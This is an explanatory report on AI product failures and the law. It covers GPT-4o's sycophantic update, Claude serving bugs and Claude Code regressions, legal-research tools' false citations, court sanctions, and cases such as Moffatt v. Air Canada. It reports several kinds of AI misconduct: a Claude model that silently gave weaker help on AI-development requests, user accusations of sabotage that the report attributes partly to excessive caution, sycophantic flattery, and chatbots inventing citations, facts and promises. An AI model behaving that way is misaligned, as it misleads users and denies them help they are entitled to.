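The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It counted thumbs up and down, and the company had just trained the model partly on such ratings, so the model could be expected to score well whether or not its answers had improved. Users also rate an answer by how they feel about it at the time, while bad advice may take weeks to do damage. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

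Only the expert testers had complained, mostly about tone and style, and none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had good results from two other sets of tests to weigh against this vague unease, and it launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the company for trusting automated tests and A/B results over its experts, which he thought was its biggest mistake. He is plainly right in hindsight, but the decision was harder at the time. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they usually did, their unease was a reason to run another test before launching, but not necessarily to cancel the launch.

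The rollout took about a day, so the new version reached everyone before slower signs of trouble could appear. OpenAI watched early usage over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night engineers quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

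OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers to try some models early. The company had not announced the April change in advance because it expected few people to notice, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

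### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that deliver Claude's answers; the models had not changed. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own services or the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

The routing error began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's systems started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer documents. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing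 it on its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This figure is much higher than the 0.8% for requests because it counts users. At a steady 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, if the system routed each message independently. But the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people received one degraded answer after another while others noticed nothing.

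The output corruption began on 25 August, after Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic did not say what share of requests was affected.

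The compiler fault had a longer history. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip, and the TPU compiler carried out some of Claude's calculations in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit. The two could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was then sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the post-mortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), its engineers installed new code that they believed fixed the underlying problem, and removed the workaround. This exposed a different flaw, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method could pick entirely the wrong ones, depending on how many requests the servers were processing together and how they were running the model, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

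Anthropic confirmed that the compiler fault had affected the small model Haiku 3.5, and it reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug in that model. The company then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient. It again did not say what share of requests the fault had affected.

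### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Before fully releasing a change to its systems, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and releases the change to a small group. Its evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Their scores also varied too much by chance.

Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 30% of those that reach the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls to 79.6%. A tester would need about 158,000 questions before the change and as many after it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls to 72% and about 440 questions each time are enough, but by then customers are noticing too. A test of any size would miss a routing error if its requests did not pass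 through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

User reports were also hard to interpret. Complaints in early August looked like the normal variation in feedback that any popular product receives. Later, three overlapping bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random deterioration. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but at first nobody connected them with a routine server change that day. Anthropic's privacy controls, which most customers would want to keep, also limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault.

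### Comparing the faults with the legal categories

The GPT-4o update resembles a design defect because every user received exactly the model that OpenAI had decided to release. An injured user could cite the previous version, which OpenAI restored within about a day, as a reasonable alternative design. Several lawsuits over self-harm now allege that GPT-4o was defectively designed, though they concern more than this update.

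The routing error and the output corruption look more like manufacturing defects, because the models were sound but some customers received something other than what Anthropic meant to deliver. In the *Ledesma* truck case, the Texas court required proof that the part had deviated from Ford's specifications. Anthropic practically concedes a similar deviation in its post-mortem, because it aims for the same quality of answer whichever chips produce it.

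Neither comparison fits completely, because the legal categories are based on makers who design a product and then build it, whereas AI developers train a model and then test it to find out how it behaves. OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so an injured person could argue that every copy of the April model departed from the intended design. That would make the fault a manufacturing defect in the entire production run, and the injured person would not have to propose an alternative design. OpenAI could reply that the design was the model it tested and approved.

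The compiler fault has features of both kinds. Engineers deliberately chose the approximate method and removed the workaround, which suggests a design defect, but only a minority of answers were faulty, as in a bad production run. It is also unclear what counts as one unit of Claude, since a user might receive a good answer and a corrupted one within a minute. An expert can examine a truck's rear axle assembly after a crash, but no faulty part was left to examine once Anthropic had corrected the servers.

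### Whether the promised changes worked

Later incidents partly test those promises. OpenAI investigated its coding agent, Codex, after complaints in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the Codex team, reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Quality also fell when the agent repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-sentence, much as Claude had done in August.

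OpenAI's Codex investigation used two methods that Anthropic's had not. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. OpenAI also moved all its employees onto the same setup as its customers, a measure whose value Anthropic learned six months later.

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced new complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. On 4 March it had lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. On 26 March it introduced a feature that deleted old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept losing its record of why it had chosen its approach. On 16 April Anthropic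 instructed the model to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop in quality.

| Fault | Period | Days until withdrawn or first fixed | Affected, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24–29 April 2025 | About 5 | All ChatGPT users of the model |
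| Claude routing error | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% |
| Claude output corruption | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | 8 | No share given |
| Claude compiler fault | 25 or 26 August – 12 September 2025 | About 18 | No share given |
| Claude Code effort setting | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | 34 | Users who kept the default |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | 15 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
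| Claude Code length limits | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 | No share given |

Anthropic could now immediately confirm that its API (the connection through which other companies' software uses Claude) and the servers behind it were working properly, which had taken weeks in 2025. But the new faults were in the product built on top of the model, where its testing was weaker. Anthropic again explained that early complaints had looked like normal variation and that its internal evaluations had at first failed to reproduce the problems. The lost-reasoning bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and trial use by staff. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and an unrelated experiment hid the bug even when they tested the public version.

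Although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests caught none of the three issues, Anthropic says its tests had shown that the medium effort setting gave slightly less intelligent results, and that it accepted the loss in exchange for speed. Anthropic misjudged what customers wanted, much as OpenAI had misjudged its testers' unease, and a more sensitive test would not have corrected that.

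Anthropic promises to have more staff use the public build, to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. It also found that a newer model, Opus 4.7, could detect the lost-reasoning bug when given the faulty code and enough of the surrounding program, while Opus 4.6 could not.

OpenAI's record is harder to judge, because the public sees some of its failures but none of the launches it blocks. In early 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I think we just screwed that up" about the latest version of ChatGPT, according to Wilkins in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*. In May two bugs degraded the GPT-5.5 model in Codex for about 48 hours, according to Editor J in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. The head of Codex acknowledged them on 15 May and declared them fixed the next day. OpenAI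 responded much faster than in 2025, but this is only one incident.

### What outsiders cannot check

Nearly every figure in these accounts comes from the companies' own logs. Outsiders can't confirm that the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, or see the A/B results that persuaded OpenAI to launch. They also can't verify Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Many customers doubted that statement in spring 2026, when *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power.

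Customers can analyse their own records, as Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, did with 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 actions. Laurenzo found that the agent had begun editing code almost at once instead of reading widely first, and that it made more mistakes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning but had not reduced it. Anthropic's post-mortem later confirmed much of what users had noticed. But the earliest change it listed was on 4 March, and Laurenzo had dated the shift from late February into early March. Cherny had also said that since early February, Opus 4.6 had varied how much it reasoned from task to task instead of working to a fixed budget. The post-mortem does not cover that earlier change, and only Anthropic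 has the records to show whether it contributed.

Researchers have built tools that let outsiders detect changes to an AI service. One method requests a single token from a model every hour and records the probabilities that the service reports for it. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applied this method to 189 services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked about some of them, two providers declined to give details. The method can reveal a change, but not its cause or whether the answers became worse.

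A stronger check compares a service's answers with those of a reference copy of the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a reference copy of GPT-4o or Claude. Contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could discourage benchmarking. None of the seven providers that offer both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

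These limits make it hard to distinguish a bug from a deliberate restriction. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its 319-page safety document revealed that the model would silently give weaker help with some requests about advanced AI development. After protests, Anthropic apologised and agreed to tell users whenever this happened (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). In November some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied training it to do so and attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution. Some of the accusers relied on Claude's own admissions, but the software founder Drew Breunig objected that asking a model proves nothing, because models nearly always apologise when challenged, even if they were right (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练*, a Chinese news report).

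### Remedies when nobody is injured

Most people who used a degraded chatbot lost only time and part of what they had paid. American product liability law generally does not compensate for these losses. It covers injury and damage to other property, while claims that a product merely works badly fall under contract and consumer law.

The quickest remedy is whatever the company offers. Anthropic offered no refund or credit in its 2025 post-mortem. In April 2026 it reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers, which gave them some free extra use. The reset was worth most to people who had nearly reached their limits and nothing to those who had already cancelled, as several heavy users said they had, according to Fortune (2026).

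A contract claim depends on what the company promised. Business contracts for hosted software often provide credits if the service is unavailable for too long, but a model that promptly returns a bad answer still counts as available. If the terms promise access to a model without stating how good its answers will be, the customer must argue that some level of quality was implied. European consumers are in a stronger position because the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services requires a service to have the quality that consumers can reasonably expect. If it falls short, they may be entitled to a price reduction. For a continuing subscription, the company must generally prove that the service was up to standard, which helps customers who have no access to its logs.

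Even a good claim may be worth very little. For someone paying $100 a month for Claude, a proportionate refund would be 40 cents if the length limits made the product 3% worse for four days, or about $157 if the product was worthless to them from 4 March to 20 April. Few people would sue alone over either sum, so claims of this kind usually depend on a class action, in which one customer sues on behalf of many.

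In a proposed class action in California, Isabelo Pascual alleges that Anthropic charged Claude subscribers full price while the service was degraded in March and April 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), Pascual also complains that a change on 26 March made customers' allowances run out faster at busy times. Anthropic admitted the faults and their dates in its post-mortem, which helps part of his case. But the faults affected different people at different times, so Anthropic can argue that each customer's loss needs separate proof.

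In *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), another customer, Karl Kahn, accuses the company of misleading marketing. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage* reports that Anthropic advertises "5x" and "20x" usage for its $100 and $200 plans, and that Kahn says they deliver far less. Neither customer has proved these allegations. Kahn's would be easier to test, because a court can count how much usage a subscriber received, while Pascual must put a price on answers that were worse than they should have been.

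## False citations in AI legal research tools

Legal research tools are easier to test than most AI products. Outsiders can check little of what AI companies report about their chatbots, but anyone can look up the earlier court decisions that lawyers cite to support their arguments, see whether each one exists and read what the court decided. Several teams have measured how often these tools are wrong.

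### The Stanford test

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. These two companies have long dominated American legal research. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that its method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

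The team, most of them at Stanford University, registered 202 questions in advance to avoid accusations of choosing ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exams. Seventy concerned law that varies by jurisdiction or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked for precedents for charging a pedestrian with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

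The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave correct information without citing a source.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
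| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, which is derived from the others, changes how Ask Practical Law AI compares with Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often overall, but only because it so rarely gave a full answer.

With 202 questions, chance could move these rates by several points. The 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n questions is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 39% for Westlaw. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is probably real. Part of the gap comes from length, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake. If Westlaw had matched Lexis's error rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained an error, which would account for roughly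 half the gap.

The interval doesn't account for disagreement over what counts as an error. An extra grader who had not seen the original labels agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing of AI-Assisted Research, based on how customers used it, had shown about 90% accuracy. The Stanford questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use. But the company had turned down the team's three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, and granted it only after the first results had appeared. The incomplete answers from Ask Practical Law AI are easier to excuse, because it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, which didn't cover many of the questions.

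LexisNexis used a narrower definition. It said its promise was "not perfection" but that every linked citation would lead to a real document. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could keep that promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question.

### Why real documents don't prevent false statements

All three tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. A model relying only on its training may invent a plausible name and date for an obscure case. Retrieval lets it copy the real ones from the documents, and the software can link each citation to a database entry. Invented cases become rare, though Magesh and colleagues mention a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025.

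Each later step can still go wrong. The search may find the wrong documents because it looks for similar text, which may be about a different rule. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", a separate idea. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers.

A retrieved document may also be on the right subject but no longer be good law. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on car searches as valid and cited the decision that had overturned it. A model may also misread what it has found. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, including one that gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. Another described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which it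 has no power to do.

These mistakes are harder to catch than an invented case. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free software that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million real ones and flags any it can't find. Software called a citator can show that a later court has overturned a decision. But somebody has to read a real, valid case to find out whether it supports the point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should measure whether sources support the claims they are cited for, because a source supports a legal claim only in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of a case.

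A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had encountered false citations in newer Westlaw and Lexis tools. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that does not support this.

### Error rates since 2025

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the Stanford study predates both Lexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). No independent team seems to have published a comparable error rate for either, so the leading products' current error rate is unknown, though tests of other systems give some idea of what to expect.

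In 2025, the testing company Vals AI tested four AI products and a group of lawyers on 210 research questions. LawNext (2025) reports that the products' answers were 79% to 81% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers' answers. Each figure has a margin of error of five or six points at this sample size, so the results can't be used to rank the AI products. Ordinary ChatGPT was as accurate as the three specialist tools but cited weaker sources, scoring 70% for authority compared with their 76%. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex, another large provider, withdrew before publication.

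The lawyers' score matters for judging all these figures, because the realistic alternative to a tool that got one answer in five wrong was a person who made more errors and took about 23 minutes per question. These rates can't be compared with Stanford's, though, because an inaccurate answer in this test was not necessarily a hallucination.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tests eight research systems, built by combining two search methods with four language models. The questions covered the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code. An answer counted as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support even one of its claims. Hallucination rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

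The best system, which paired GPT-5 with a simple keyword search, hallucinated in 8% of answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection. In the data protection test, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but each answer contained about 18 claims. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.5% figure, but a lawyer who wants to rely on a whole answer needs to know the 20% figure. With a more sophisticated search that matches text by meaning, GPT-5's hallucination rate on data protection rose from 20% to 36%.

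Newer models still make the subtler mistakes. Hicks cites November 2026 research from Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions courts had set aside or conceded points their client didn't need to give up.

### Why a model guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes false statements by language models to how the models are trained and tested. Training a model to imitate text produces some errors even if the text contains none. Later training and testing could discourage these errors, but most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three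 gave a wrong one.

The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and tell the model how heavily. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model with confidence p should expect

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, the examiner sets c = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should decline.

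Applied to the Stanford results, with incomplete answers worth nothing, this penalty changes the ranking.

| Tool | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 14 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | −57 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | −31 |

Westlaw scores higher than Ask Practical Law AI if errors carry no penalty, but lower once the penalty exceeds about 1.4 points per error. At a penalty of 3 points, both score below zero, which is what a tool would score by answering "I don't know" to every question. That penalty may even be too low for a lawyer who copies answers straight into a brief. But a lawyer who reads every case loses only some time to a bad answer, and might prefer the tool that attempts more questions.

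A scoring rule can help only if the model can roughly estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models can detect when none of the available answers is right. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage citing a case and asked which of several holdings (the points a court actually decided) belonged to that case. Demir removed the correct holding from 1,670 questions, so the right response to those was "none of these". Six text-generating models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of them. These were inexpensive models on low reasoning settings and saw only a short passage, so a full research product may well do better.

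The most cautious system in the test was Jev, a "decision model" that gives probabilities instead of writing text. It chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions without a right one, but it also declined 26% of the questions that did have one, compared with under 8% for the text-generating models. Demir got a better balance by pairing the best text-generating model with a decision model and accepting an answer only if both gave it. This halved the wrong citations and left the other answers for a person to check.

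### Counting false citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but according to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In October, Demir counted 933 cases, out of the 2,203 then listed, in which someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

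None of this gives an error rate, because a false citation enters Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, only if someone notices it, a court discusses it in a decision and Charlotin finds the decision. Charlotin warns that the database omits the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. It also includes a few cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was used.

The number of filings that people wrote with AI is also unknown, so a true rate can't be calculated. Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares an earlier count of 955 American cases with about 40 million filed since the start of 2023, or roughly one in 41,000, in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. This comparison makes the problem look tiny because most of those 40 million cases had nothing to do with AI. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, mentions two studies that detected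 AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, but software that detects AI writing also makes mistakes.

The number of reported cases has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, according to Robert. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered. Better models are a plausible cause, but lawyers may also have become more careful, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise as more decisions come to light. A study that Demir cites found no consistent fall in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

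The database also cannot show which tools are safest. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed 587 American entries involving lawyers and found that only 117 named the tool. About 57 named ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT has far more users than those products, so even the entries that name a tool are a poor measure of relative risk.

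### Why the lawyer pays

American courts sanction the person who signed the filing. The leading case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, mainly because they had kept defending the fake decisions.

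Penalties have grown since then. By Vaquill's count, the median sum in American cases involving lawyers is $3,000 and the largest is just over $110,000, though some of these sums cover the other side's legal fees. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases, though Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) lists other serious misconduct.

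Using a specialist tool is no defence. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), after a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit said that the risk of error remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

The usual justification for holding the lawyer responsible is that the lawyer can most easily prevent the harm. Lawyers have always had to read what they cite, and Clio notes that they are likewise responsible for mistakes by a typist or junior colleague. The court also has direct authority over the lawyers who appear before it, but not over a software company that is not a party to the case. If vendors covered the fines, lawyers would have less reason to check their citations.

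This reasoning is much stronger for invented cases than for misread ones. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs two minutes to confirm that a case exists and 15 to read the relevant part. Confirming all 20 costs $200, while reading them costs $1,500. If the only risk is a $3,000 fine, confirming is worthwhile when the chance of being fined is above about 7%, but reading is worthwhile only when it is above 50%. Suspension, damage to the client's case and the other side's costs make the true stakes much higher. But reading all 20 still takes five hours, which is a large part of the time the tool was supposed to save.

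The vendor can also measure how often its product misreads cases and fix the fault for every customer at once, whereas a lawyer sees only a few answers and may not be allowed to test more. LexisNexis's terms, for example, prohibited automated access at the time of the Stanford test. Thomson Reuters invites small firms to "cite with confidence" using CoCounsel, and a company that advertises this way has a weak case for making customers who believed it bear the whole loss.

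Courts could keep the present rule and still let vendors share the loss. The lawyer would pay the court's penalty and then claim from the vendor under the contract or for misleading advertising. Such a claim would be difficult because product liability law rarely covers purely financial losses, a vendor that promises working links has not promised that its tool will read the cases correctly, and the vendor will point out that the lawyer had a professional duty to check. The claim would be strongest if the tool invented a case after the vendor promised that it could not.

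False citations also appear in consultants' reports, where there is no judge to discipline the writers. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm charged the country's employment department about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system behind welfare penalties. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's recommendations still stood. The government could recover some of its money because it had hired a professional firm under a contract it could enforce.

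### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

An opponent who has to answer many AI-written filings has no contract with anyone involved. If the person who filed them has no lawyer and little money, the opponent may recover nothing through sanctions. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued the AI's developer in a federal court in Illinois to recover the costs of answering such filings.

According to Nippon's allegations, which Kalish summarises, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. She gave their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed, so she dismissed her lawyers and used it to pursue two lawsuits with more than 60 filings. One filing contained an invented citation, but Nippon would have suffered most of its loss even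 if every citation had been real, because it had to respond to litigation it thought it had paid to end.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and that it can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Kalish thinks OpenAI is contradicting itself by praising the chatbot's legal work while describing it as a mere predictor of words. But the two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything.

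Nippon's better reply is that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and, Nippon alleges, knew of these conversations because it monitored chats. Nippon also argues that product liability law makes a company responsible for its tool. That principle is a poor match for Nippon's claims, because interfering with a contract generally requires intent and strict liability for a defect does not.

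The licensing claim has a different difficulty. Nippon relied on a statute that courts have mostly applied to unlicensed individuals. A later Illinois law, from 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services and looks like the natural basis for a claim against OpenAI. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. As of 9 October 2026, both sides had submitted their arguments and the case was still pending. If the judge refuses to dismiss it, Nippon will still have to prove that ChatGPT's answers, and not simply Dela Torre's determination to reopen the case, caused its costs.

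## Chatbots that made false promises or false accusations

Nippon's case is still pending, but courts have decided other claims against companies whose chatbots gave people false information. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund. In December 2025 a court in Hangzhou, China, dismissed a claim against a developer whose chatbot had invented a university campus and promised compensation if the information was wrong.

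### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the site's chatbot about "bereavement fares", which Air Canada offers at a reduced price after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after travel.

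Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, for CA$794.98 and CA$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. The following February, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

The tribunal, which handles small claims, treated the complaint as a negligent misrepresentation claim. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

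Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also pointed out that the linked page was correct, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

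Rivers found Air Canada careless on very little evidence. The airline did not describe its chatbot, which may not have used a large language model, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month. It also did not show what it had done to keep the chatbot's answers accurate. If it had produced test records, Rivers would have had to decide how much testing was enough. Instead, Rivers relied on the wrong answer and the lack of any explanation for it, a standard that in practice comes close to strict liability. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the document that contains its conditions of carriage, but it never supplied a copy, so that defence failed too.

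Rivers awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tickets would have cost at a bereavement fare of $380 each way, which an airline employee had quoted by phone. Two $10 errors in the itemised sums each reduced the damages, which should have been $670.88.

### The Hangzhou judgment

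In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a Chinese university, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist and repeated the claim when he objected. After he produced proof, it offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, but for only 9,999 yuan.

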